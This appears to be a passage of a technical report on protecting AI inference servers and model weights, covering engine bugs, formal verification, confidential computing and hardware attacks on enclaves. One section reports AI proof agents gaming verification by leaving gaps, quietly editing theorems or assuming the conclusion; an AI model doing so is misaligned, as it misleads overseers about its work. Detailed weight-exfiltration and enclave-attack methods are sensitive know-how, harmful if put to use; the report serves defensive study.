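| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 7 | 7 | One request changes another user's reply |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 | One user's requests starve everyone else's |
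| Crash or freeze | 2 | 1 | The server process stops |

By July the total had risen to 16, with 10 confirmed, according to Brachfeld (2026), writing for the university. Four had received CVE identifiers, the labels used in the standard public catalogue of security flaws.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of one cache bug by having an 8-billion-parameter model solve school arithmetic problems alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. One problem asks how many baby outfits a woman has after receiving 24, then twice that number, then 15. The model answered 87 in all ten runs when the problem ran alone, and 63 in all ten when it ran alongside the triggering request. The wrong reply was fluent and well formatted, but it left out the first 24 outfits. Because the server reported no error, a user would probably blame the model, and the operator might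 too.

Evidence that users can read one another's prompts is weaker. Brachfeld writes that one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session in some cases. The paper describes a victim's reply that contained a value copied from another request, but its controlled test suggests a different mechanism. When the researchers replaced the trigger with unrelated text, the corrupted replies stayed bit-for-bit identical, so the attacker's text had not leaked into them. The attacker also could not choose a victim or dictate the wrong answer. Silent corruption is well established, but the paper does not show that an attacker could read a particular person's prompts.

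A single attacker sending one request at a time caused the slowdown in vLLM. Without the attack, eight other clients waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for their first token. During 47 minutes of attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median of 18.8 seconds. The attacker's request gave the CPU so much work at each step that the operating system kept pausing the engine's main loop, which serves every user. A fairer scheduler inside the engine would not have helped, because the scheduler can't run while the loop is paused. Service returned to normal once the attack stopped.

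SGLang crashed because of a bug in how it handled LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that customise a model for one customer. When requests for different adapters arrived milliseconds apart and the cache was under pressure, the scheduler's list of active adapters no longer matched the adapters in memory. A built-in check detected the invalid batch and stopped the process. GRIEF found the bug after about two minutes, and replaying the recorded trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

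All of these attacks used valid requests and ordinary user access, and none gave the attacker the weights or control of the engine. The researchers tested their own servers, mostly with a very small model on a single GPU. Modified or private engines may have different bugs. Fuzzing also cannot show that no bugs remain, because that would require a proof that the engine meets a specification.

### What a specification should say

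Zhao and colleagues state the isolation rule in words: a request's output should depend only on its own prompt and any sharing the operator has configured. Let out(*r*, *C*) be the reply to request *r* when the engine is also handling the set of requests *C*. The obvious formal version is:

out(*r*, *C*) = out(*r*, *C*′) for all *C* and *C*′

This is noninterference between users. The specification can account for random choices during sampling by treating the random numbers as part of *r*. However, many correct engines would violate the equation because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Then (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Accelerators may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. An operator can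 use arithmetic that always adds in the same order, which is usually slower, or accept a weaker rule.

A weaker rule about the cache looks much easier to prove. Suppose request *r* uses adapter *a*, and block *b* in its table ends at token *k*. Then:

contents(*b*) = KV(*a*, tokens 1 to *k* of *r*)

Here KV stands for the values the model computes from that adapter and those tokens. The proof would need to show only that the engine never lists a block under the wrong request, much as AWS's engine must never map a page into the wrong virtual machine. It would not need to explain what the model does with the values. The rule would be false if Bob's table still listed block 31 after Carol had overwritten it. The SGLang crash violates a similar rule, that every adapter in a batch must be in memory. Both rules concern lists and counters, which proof tools handle well. The proof would still assume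 that the accelerator code that reads the blocks is correct, until someone verified that code too.

"The engine never writes the weights to an output" is harder to state. Strict noninterference would rule out every useful reply, and a ban on copying the weights' bytes is too weak, because an attacker could encrypt them first. Developers can instead prove a limit on how much information leaves. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2<sup>17</sup>) tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so sending it out takes at least 470 billion tokens. At 1,600 tokens per second per server, that would take one server more than nine years, but a thousand servers less than four days. The limit holds even if an attacker controls the engine, as long as a verified reply monitor, like the one in the seL4 example, lets only tokens through, at a fixed rate.

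The best candidate for a proof is the rule that the loaded model must match its signed hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and the developer's signature shows which fingerprint is genuine. The specification is that if the engine starts serving, the signature on hash *h* is valid and hash(loaded bytes) = *h*. The program that checks this can be small, but it must hash the same bytes it passes to the accelerator. If it checked the file and then read it again, an attacker could swap the file in between. Engines often split the weights between chips or convert them to a more compact format, so the specification must cover those steps too. The check would still accept a poisoned model if the developer had signed it.

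Guarantees about speed are the hardest to formalise. It is possible to prove that a scheduler gives every request a turn within a certain number of steps, but in the vLLM attack the steps stopped. A useful theorem would need a model of how long the operating system, CPU and accelerator take, and nobody has one for a modern GPU server.

### Has AI made proofs cheap enough?

Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a 2026 RAND study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The main objection has always been the effort required, since an inference engine changes constantly and is much larger than seL4, whose first proof took 11 person-years.

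Google DeepMind provided the best evidence that AI is speeding up software verification when it verified the core cryptographic code of the messaging app Signal in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks, and quotes the researchers as saying that such a task has historically taken expert teams years. AI agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

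The agents began by describing in Lean how an Arm processor and a Linux process behave. They and the researchers then specified what the cryptography should guarantee. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning about the protocol, and 5.3 million lines connect it to the compiled program. Because the proof applies to the compiled program, it doesn't require trusting the compiler, unlike AWS's proofs.

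People have to trust the specifications and the description of the machine, which Libnanews' *Signal* estimates at about 26,000 lines. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but more than three times the length of seL4's abstract specification. The proofs assume that the low-level cryptographic functions work correctly, and they do not cover the rest of the app.

Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google declined to say what the project cost, and that the researchers acknowledged a head start from earlier proofs about smaller parts of Signal's code. The project took four weeks, but its computing bill could have been very large. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, gives a more direct comparison from a smaller project. Verifying the borrow checker for the Move programming language, which checks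 how programs use references to data, took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, AI cut the time to between a fifth and a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

Another project tests whether this works for old C code not written with proofs in mind. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up connections for WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted networks. At the rate of seL4's first proof, that would take one person about a year and a half. Galois hopes to do it in days or weeks. It is using established tools for C, while the company Math, Inc. attempts the same proof in Lean. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded the project. If the attempt fails, the teams will document where the tools or the AI fell short. Until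 they report an outcome, the project is evidence of what its backers consider plausible but not of how much work such a proof now takes.

Verifying part of the signed-hash check may already be feasible. In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), AI agents helped verify a C implementation of ML-DSA, a standard method for digital signatures. The delivered proof files total 142,152 lines. A person still specified the interfaces and outside assumptions and reviewed the result.

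A complete inference engine is much harder to verify than Signal. Signal's developers have published precise descriptions of their protocol, and cryptographers broadly agree on what it should guarantee. vLLM has no comparable specification. Much of it is written in Python, it relies on large numerical libraries, and its most important calculations run on GPUs that their manufacturers do not fully document. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, as saying there is "a long distance to go" before DeepMind's method scales to all software.

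Engineers could start by moving the cache tables out of the engine into a small separate component, as AWS did with its stage-two tables. The engine would have to request every block from this component. AI could then repeat the proof whenever the component changed, while the rest of the engine remained unverified.

### Proving the wrong thing

If a specification forgets to forbid something, a program that does it will still pass the proof. Suppose an engineer writes this rule for the cache:

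A request may reuse a block if the block's tokens match its own.

The rule sounds reasonable but is incomplete, because the stored values for a token also depend on all the tokens before it. The values for "bank" differ after "river" and after "savings". They also depend on the adapter. An engine that follows the rule could give one customer's request a block computed with another customer's adapter, which is one of the errors GRIEF looks for. An AI agent might prove within minutes that the engine follows the rule. The proof would be valid, and checking it again would not reveal that the rule is incomplete.

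Agents can make this worse by producing proofs faster than people can read the specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the DeepMind team as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and the team spent most of its effort on specifications.

Mistakes of this kind occur. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes an AI-written protocol in which Alice and Bob computed a key from both their secret strings, although neither had access to both. Lean could have checked theorems about this protocol even though nobody could have carried it out. Human reviewers found the error. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of how some companies advertise verified code, reports two errors in the specification of an encryption method in libcrux, a verified cryptography library, and another in a proof that the documentation called complete.

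An AI agent that fails to prove a theorem can also produce a file that compiles but proves nothing. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) lists ways this can happen. The agent may leave a gap in the proof, quietly edit the theorem, or add the desired conclusion as an assumption. Automatic checks catch much of this if the agent cannot alter the original theorem, but they don't show whether that theorem was the right one to prove.

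DeepMind therefore had human experts review every specification. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Chaudhuri does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to letting a candidate set their own exam. The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases the system proved the altered code insecure, so the specifications were at least strict enough to exclude those bugs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) adds conventional tests after the proof, such as checking whether the program can communicate with independently written software, because these can expose errors that the specification missed.

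Developers of inference engines could use GRIEF's findings in the same way, by trying to prove that an old version of vLLM with a confirmed cache bug satisfies the new specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak.

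## Confidential inference: decrypting weights only inside attested hardware

A model's owner often rents the machines that serve it. Even a fully verified inference engine would not protect the weights if the company running those machines could read their memory. Confidential computing makes part of a computer's memory unreadable to the people and software that manage the computer. The weights arrive encrypted, and the owner releases the decryption key only after the hardware signs a statement that identifies the program running in the protected memory.

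Engineers call the protected part a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. The processor stops the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading the enclave's memory, and switches off debugging functions that could reveal what the program inside is doing. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026). A protected virtual machine is easier to use because existing software runs in it unchanged, but its operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base.

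Homomorphic encryption would avoid this dependence on hardware, but Forough and colleagues put its overhead at two to four orders of magnitude. At that rate, a reply that now takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

In the 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner encrypts the weights with a data key before the model reaches the cloud, then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the key management service. This "wrapped" data key cannot be decrypted without the service, so the owner can store it next to the weights.

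The program that will run in the enclave is a general-purpose loader. It receives weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The loader itself is not secret, and it must not contain any passwords or keys, because anyone who obtained the file could extract them. Loading a model then takes seven steps:

1. A program on the host starts the enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it. The host also carries all the enclave's messages, since the enclave has no other connection to the outside.
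2. During start-up, the hardware measures the enclave by computing hashes of its software.
3. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can decrypt it.
4. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurements and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those the owner has approved.
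6. If they match, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

A measurement can cover a whole sequence of software in one short number. Let *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the pieces in the order they load, from the firmware to the loader, and let *H* be the hash function. Starting from *m*<sub>0</sub> = 0, the hardware computes:

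*m*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*m*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *c*<sub>*i*</sub>)

If somebody changes one byte of any piece, or loads two pieces in a different order, the final value changes and the key service does not release the key.

The fresh public key prevents a different attack, in which someone who controls the host copies a genuine attestation document. If the attacker sends the copy to the key service, they receive a data key that only the real enclave can decrypt. If they replace the public key in the document with their own, the signature no longer matches. The key service can also require each document to include a random number it has just issued, which stops attackers from reusing old documents.

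*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how to build such a system with Intel TDX on Microsoft's Azure cloud. An Intel service verifies the hardware's signature and issues a token, a key broker compares the token with its policy, and a key management system then applies its own policy. A mistake in one policy therefore does not necessarily release the key. However, Intel's service becomes part of the trusted computing base, because an attacker who controlled it could issue a token for any program. The draft claims only that the key stays protected "under normal operation", on a platform with current security patches and a configuration that attestation has verified.

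Users can protect their prompts in the same way. The user's device checks the enclave's attestation document and encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key, so neither the cloud provider nor the gateway can read the prompt as it passes through. An operator who wants a content filter therefore has to move it into the enclave.

### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The table shows what an attacker gains in each case by stealing the model owner's administrator account at the cloud provider.

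| Key service | What the stolen account gives the attacker | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | The weights, after a simple change to the key's policy | The provider can also reach the keys |
| A machine the owner runs elsewhere | Encrypted files, and the ability to start or stop genuine enclaves | The owner has to build and defend the service |
| Inside the enclave | The same as above | The key may be lost if the enclave stops |

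The first option is the most convenient because some cloud key services can already check attestation documents. But attestation does not protect the weights once an attacker can edit the rule that requires it.

With the second option, the attacker needs to break into another machine, which should have separate administrators and passwords. But the service is difficult for the owner to build, because it must protect its keys, communicate over an outside network and check attestation documents correctly. If it accepted a document without properly verifying the signature, an attacker could run a malicious enclave and receive the key.

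The third option removes the editable policy. The rules for using the key are part of the measured program, so changing them changes the measurement. RAND's two highest levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this arrangement. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key. Operators can keep one enclave running all the time and hold the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut would erase it, so they also need a second enclave with the same key or another way to supply the weights again.

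If the model was trained outside an enclave, somebody probably still has an unencrypted copy of the weights, and stealing that copy is easier than breaking into the enclave. The owner can destroy the copy once the encrypted version works, or train the model inside enclaves too.

An inference server needs the decryption key only while it loads the model. Owners of especially dangerous models can therefore keep the key service offline most of the time and connect it when a server has to start. They should also log every decryption, because a request made when no server was starting suggests an attack.

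### What attestation leaves unproved

A valid attestation document shows that genuine hardware loaded software with a particular hash, provided nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key. It does not show that the software is free of bugs. If an operator put a version of vLLM with one of GRIEF's cache bugs into an enclave, the measurement would match the approved value, and one customer's request could still corrupt another's reply.

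The measurement also describes the software as it was at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the model-file parser to run their own code inside the enclave, a new attestation document would still contain the original hash. An attacker who controls the host has good opportunities to find such bugs, because all the enclave's traffic passes through the host. For example, they can pose as a storage server or a name server and send the enclave malformed replies.

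Old versions of a loader are a further risk. After developers release a new version to fix a flaw, the old one still has a valid measurement. If the owner forgets to remove that measurement from the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the known flaw and obtain the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". Some enclaves can also start in a debug mode that lets the host inspect them, so if a key service releases the key to an enclave in this mode, the host can read it.

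The owner must therefore know what the approved program does. All parties need to be able to review its source code and use reproducible builds to confirm that the measured file came from that code. Review is realistic for a small loader, but much less so for a virtual machine that contains Linux, Python, PyTorch and a GPU driver, any of which could leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

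Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists similar limits for the company's own reference design, which runs each group of containers (packaged applications) in a protected virtual machine. The design does not protect against flaws in the application, which must also secure its own network connections and storage. Whoever runs the infrastructure can still stop the workload.

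### Extending the boundary to the accelerator

The accelerator's memory also has to be inside the boundary, and engineers can arrange this in three ways:

| Arrangement | How the weights travel | Who can read them on the way |
|---|---|---|
| CPU enclave and accelerator enclave | The CPU enclave decrypts them, then encrypts them again for the accelerator | Software in the CPU enclave |
| Accelerator enclave alone | They stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator | Nobody, if the encryption holds |
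| Bridged device | The CPU enclave decrypts them and sends them unencrypted | Software in the CPU enclave, and anyone who can tap the connection |

A bridged device lacks confidential computing features or does not use them, so the CPU or hypervisor ensures that only the enclave can reach it. This lets operators use older or simpler accelerators, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the arrangement "is not airtight".

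Nvidia's GPUs use the first arrangement. The GPU driver runs in the CPU enclave and handles the weights, so it stays in the trusted computing base, as in the seL4 inference server. When only the accelerator has an enclave, the host's driver just forwards encrypted data.

### Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia builds a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture. At start-up, Nvidia's attestation service checks a report from the GPU and measurements from an Intel or AMD enclave on the CPU. The protected virtual machine receives the decryption key only if both match the reference values. This check usually happens once, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

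A model split across several GPUs also needs protected links between them. Nvidia's HGX B200 and B300 systems can encrypt the traffic among up to eight GPUs. A model that needs more than eight has to send data beyond the protected group. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that confidential computing would cover a whole rack of 72 GPUs in Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

Nvidia measured the overhead on an HGX B300 running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on SGLang. Each request was for a 1,024-token reply. The table gives Nvidia's figures for the loss in tokens per second.

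| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Even the worst result, a loss of 7.5 per cent, is affordable, since an operator would need about 1,081 servers to do the work of 1,000. Nvidia's statement that protected inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance describes the better cases. The company also says it measured how long users wait for the first token, but its results table omits that figure.

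Most of the overhead comes from encrypting the instructions that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each launch of a GPU program adds a fixed amount of overhead, so many small launches are slowed more than a few large ones. Nvidia and SGLang's developers reduced the overhead by grouping launches and by changing some data transfers so that they no longer block the scheduler. The measurements include these changes, so an operator with older software may see larger losses.

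*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's levels, identifies two weaknesses in this design. Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU enclave, so an attacker who breaks the enclave can bypass them. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial products are meant to resist. The draft instead calls for an accelerator that can block the host from accessing its memory, whatever the host's software does.

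### Ascend-CC: leaving the CPU out

In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) prototyped such an accelerator by changing the firmware and software of a Huawei Ascend 910A. Most of the team worked at Huawei. They wanted to exclude the CPU from the trusted computing base because researchers have repeatedly broken CPU enclaves through side channels, and because a protected virtual machine adds its whole operating system to that base.

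In Ascend-CC, the host can initially write to the accelerator's memory, since it has to copy the encrypted model and prompt there. When the host gives the command to run the model, the accelerator does the following:

1. It removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the prompt and the intermediate results.
2. It checks that the host has submitted the approved operations in the approved order.
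3. It decrypts the model and the prompt, then runs the model.
4. It encrypts the output with a key it shares with the user.
5. It lets the host read the encrypted output, and erases the prompt before the host can use that memory again.

The accelerator must lock its memory before it decrypts the weights, because otherwise the host could copy the decrypted weights before the lock took effect. The host can interrupt the process, but decryption cannot begin until the accelerator's memory manager has confirmed the lock. The accelerator also rejects any request to copy out memory that holds the model, so the host cannot extract the weights by giving their address as the location of the output.

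Dhar and colleagues report an overhead of 0.028 per cent for inference with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. A 125-million-parameter model ran 0.91 per cent slower with prompts of that length and 16 per cent slower with 50-token prompts, because encryption takes up a larger share of a short job. Loading the smaller model took 50 to 71 per cent longer. The accelerator could decrypt up to 6.1 gigabytes per second, so a terabyte of weights would take one chip almost three minutes.

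These figures are hard to compare with Nvidia's. The team processed one request at a time on a single accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model. A frontier model would need many accelerators and protected links between them, and the team did not test that setup.

Ascend-CC removes the host from the trusted computing base, but that base is still larger than "only the accelerator" suggests. The Ascend chip has its own control processor, which runs a small version of Linux that manages the memory lock, so someone has to examine this firmware. The security analysis is an informal argument with no machine-checked proof, and it excludes side channels and attacks on availability.

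### Composition attacks

Step 2 in the list above deals with composition attacks, in which someone leaks data by combining operations that the owner has individually authorised. Encryption and signatures alone do not prevent these attacks.

Suppose the first layer of a model multiplies an input *x* by a table of weights *W*:

*x* = (1, 0), *W* = ((3, 5), (2, 7)), *xW* = (3, 5)

The result is the first row of *W*. With *x* = (0, 1), the result is the second row, (2, 7). This is harmless in normal use because dozens of further layers transform the result before anything leaves the accelerator. But a malicious host could schedule the multiplication and then immediately schedule the operation that returns the output, which would give it the weights one row at a time. Both programs would pass the accelerator's signature check, since the model needs both.

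Encrypting the output with the user's key does not help either, because the attacker can sign up as a user. Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism against composition attacks. In Nvidia's arrangement, the software in the CPU enclave chooses the operations, so an attacker first has to take over that software, which an ordinary bug in the inference engine might allow.

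The draft standard proposes two defences. The first is to verify the whole sequence of operations, as Ascend-CC does with message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short code that only someone with the secret key can compute. If a model consists of the programs *B*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub> and *B*<sub>3</sub>, and the model's owner shares the key *K* with the accelerator, the owner computes:

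MAC<sub>*K*</sub>(*B*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub>, *B*<sub>3</sub>)

Before running anything, the accelerator computes the same code from the programs the host submitted. If the host leaves out *B*<sub>2</sub>, changes the order or adds a copying operation, the codes differ and the accelerator stops. A second code, made with the user's key, covers the memory addresses where the programs start, so the host cannot redirect a step to a different program.

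Dhar and colleagues describe a check on which programs run and in what order, but they don't describe a similar check on where each program finds its data. A reviewer should ask whether a host could keep the approved order but point one step at the wrong part of memory.

Sequence checks also fit poorly with modern serving software. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang may change the batch with every token and switch between customers' adapters, so the approved list would have to cover a very large number of variations. Training and research are even less predictable.

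The second defence is to use fewer, larger operations. Developers already combine several steps into one "fused kernel" to make models faster. If a single program ran all the layers and returned only the next token, the host could not request intermediate results. Someone would have to verify that this program does not leak weights, alone or in combination with the other permitted programs, and a proof would need a reliable description of how the GPU behaves. Operators could adopt this defence without waiting for new chip features, but their engineers would have more work. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either defence is practical for inference, training, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings.

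### Sending weights to a customer's own machines

Some customers, such as governments, want to run a proprietary model on infrastructure they control. The model's developer then has to worry that the customer, who may own the building and the servers, will copy the model even if a contract forbids it.

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. The developer signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet before it can decrypt the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange similar to the seven steps above. The customer's workload asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The CPU and, if the conditions require it, the GPU then produce attestation documents that tie the challenge to a measurement of the workload and to a fresh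 key. The broker checks that the signatures and the certificates behind them are valid, that no one has revoked those certificates, and that the documents are recent. It sends the decryption key, encrypted for that workload, only if these checks pass.

The developer can withdraw access later, for instance if the customer's hardware turns out to have a flaw. If the developer refuses to release the key, the workload can't start again. But a workload that is already running has the key in memory, so it would need to be programmed to stop when the developer withdraws permission.

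OPAQUE published 91 tests that other developers can use to check their own versions of the software. All 91 pass, but they test only the protocol's logic. They use made-up attestation documents and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python program with a placeholder key, without hardware protection. The tests are useful for finding programming mistakes, such as a broker that accepts an expired challenge, but they don't show whether a particular server protects its secrets.

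OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is evidence that the distributed program matches the published code, but not that the code is secure.

The standard cannot detect a stolen signing key. A customer who extracts the key from a chip can sign a false attestation document that the broker cannot distinguish from a real one. Help Net Security reports that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and that OPAQUE refers to this work without claiming to have solved the problem. This matters more here than in an ordinary cloud because the customer the developer wants to guard against has the machine in its own building.

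### If the cryptography fails

Everything in this section assumes that attackers cannot break the underlying cryptography. Confidential inference uses several kinds, and each would fail differently:

| Method | What it does | What an attacker could do after breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption, such as AES | Encrypts the weights and the enclave's memory | Read any encrypted copy of the weights |
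| Public-key encryption and key exchange | Delivers the data key to the enclave | Recover the key from recorded network traffic |
| Digital signatures | Prove that an attestation document is genuine | Invent an enclave that does not exist and receive the key |
| Hash functions | Measure the software | Build a malicious program with an approved measurement |

Breaking signatures would be especially serious, since the attacker could get the key without touching the hardware. Breaking the first two methods would also expose weights stolen earlier, because an attacker can steal encrypted weights today, record the messages that deliver the key, and decrypt both when a better method of attack becomes available. The theft of an encrypted file is therefore still a security incident, at least for a model that will be valuable or dangerous for years.

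Operators can also misuse a sound method. AES-GCM, a standard way of using AES, combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits that depends on the key and on a number called a nonce. If an operator encrypts two files, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, with the same key and nonce, both get the same stream. Combining the encrypted files *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> then cancels it out:

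*c*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *c*<sub>2</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *p*<sub>2</sub>

Here ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is a public open-weight model and *p*<sub>2</sub> is a company's secret fine-tuned version, anyone with both encrypted files can calculate the secret weights without the key. AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes with one nonce, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 15 nonces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the size of model weights makes it easier to exceed a cipher's limits than in most other uses of encryption.

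During 2026, AI models began to weaken the assumption itself. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on a reduced version of AES. AES scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds, depending on key length, and the attack works only on a version with fewer rounds. Claude also significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method intended to withstand quantum computers. Neither result affected systems in use.

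In a joint statement published in December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. They have restricted access to the details and do not name the affected methods, but they urge everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards quickly. Those standards cover key exchange and signatures, both of which confidential inference needs, so the weaknesses are probably in the older methods for those two jobs.

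OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Key services and enclave programs can change methods through a software update, but the signing keys that manufacturers build into processors and GPUs may be much harder to replace. If a chip can produce only an older type of signature and that type proves weak, its owner may have to buy new hardware to make attestation reliable again.

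## Physical attacks, side channels and memory faults in the hardware

Confidential inference can fail even if nobody breaks the encryption, because it also depends on the hardware behaving as specified. Researchers have shown that hardware doesn't always do so, by plugging circuit boards into servers, measuring small delays, and inducing errors in memory cells. Some of these attacks need a few minutes of physical access to the machine, while others need only permission to run a program on it.

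### Circuit boards between processor and memory

A server's main memory consists of modules that plug into sockets near the processor. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket and can record or alter the traffic between the module and the processor. Confidential computing encrypts the data in that traffic, which should make an interposer useless.

Memory encryption did not hide the addresses a program accesses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues) showed that an observer can read these addresses and see which parts of memory the program uses. On an inference server, that could reveal prompts. If the table that turns tokens into numbers is in host memory, the address of each lookup identifies the token, at least when the processor has no cached copy. The equipment for such attacks seemed too expensive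 for most people. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier figure of about $170,000, but built their own setup for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The table compares TEE.fail with three related attacks. The details on WireTap come from SecurityWeek and from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, those on Battering RAM from KU Leuven, and those on the newest attack from *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor.

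| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Extracted an Intel SGX attestation key within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects reads and writes | Read and changed memory that SGX protects |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Extracted an attestation key valid for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD protected virtual machine |
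| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Read and changed protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX |

The attacker also needs control of the host's system software, but confidential computing should protect against an attacker who has it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes.

None of these boards reaches the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, because it sits inside the chip's package, where there is no socket for an interposer. In Nvidia's arrangement, however, the decryption key passes through host memory, and so do the plaintext weights while the model loads.

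### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Intel's server processors encrypt memory in small blocks with a method called AES-XTS. For a block of data *p* at physical address *a*, the processor stores:

*c* = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*p* ⊕ *T*<sub>*a*</sub>) ⊕ *T*<sub>*a*</sub>

*E*<sub>*K*</sub> is encryption with the key *K*, and *T*<sub>*a*</sub> is a secret number that depends on the address. For a given address, both the key and this number stay the same from one write to the next, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written there twice produces the same ciphertext.

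Suppose an enclave stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, and an observer uses an interposer to record the ciphertexts from four writes: 7A, 7A, C3, 7A (shortened here). The observer cannot decrypt them but can see that the answer changed at the third write and then changed back. If other evidence shows that the first answer was yes, the observer can infer the other three. With enough such evidence, the observer can build a dictionary that maps ciphertext to plaintext, which Intel says is how WireTap works.

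Model weights would be fairly well protected against a ciphertext dictionary, because a block of weights can have a very large number of possible values and the server usually writes each block only once. Cryptographic keys are more exposed. A signing program often processes a secret number a few bits at a time, each time fetching one of a small set of values from memory. Chuang and colleagues recognised those values by their ciphertexts and recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature.

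*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's older SGX for consumer machines resisted such attacks because its ciphertext changed with every write. It could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, though, and Intel gave up this defence to protect up to a terabyte on servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can fix the encryption in current processors, so operators will have to wait for new chips.

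### One stolen key, any number of false machines

An extracted attestation key is more dangerous than any data on the attacked server. When a key service checks an attestation document, it normally accepts a signature from any genuine Intel processor with up-to-date firmware. It cannot check who is using the attestation key, or where.

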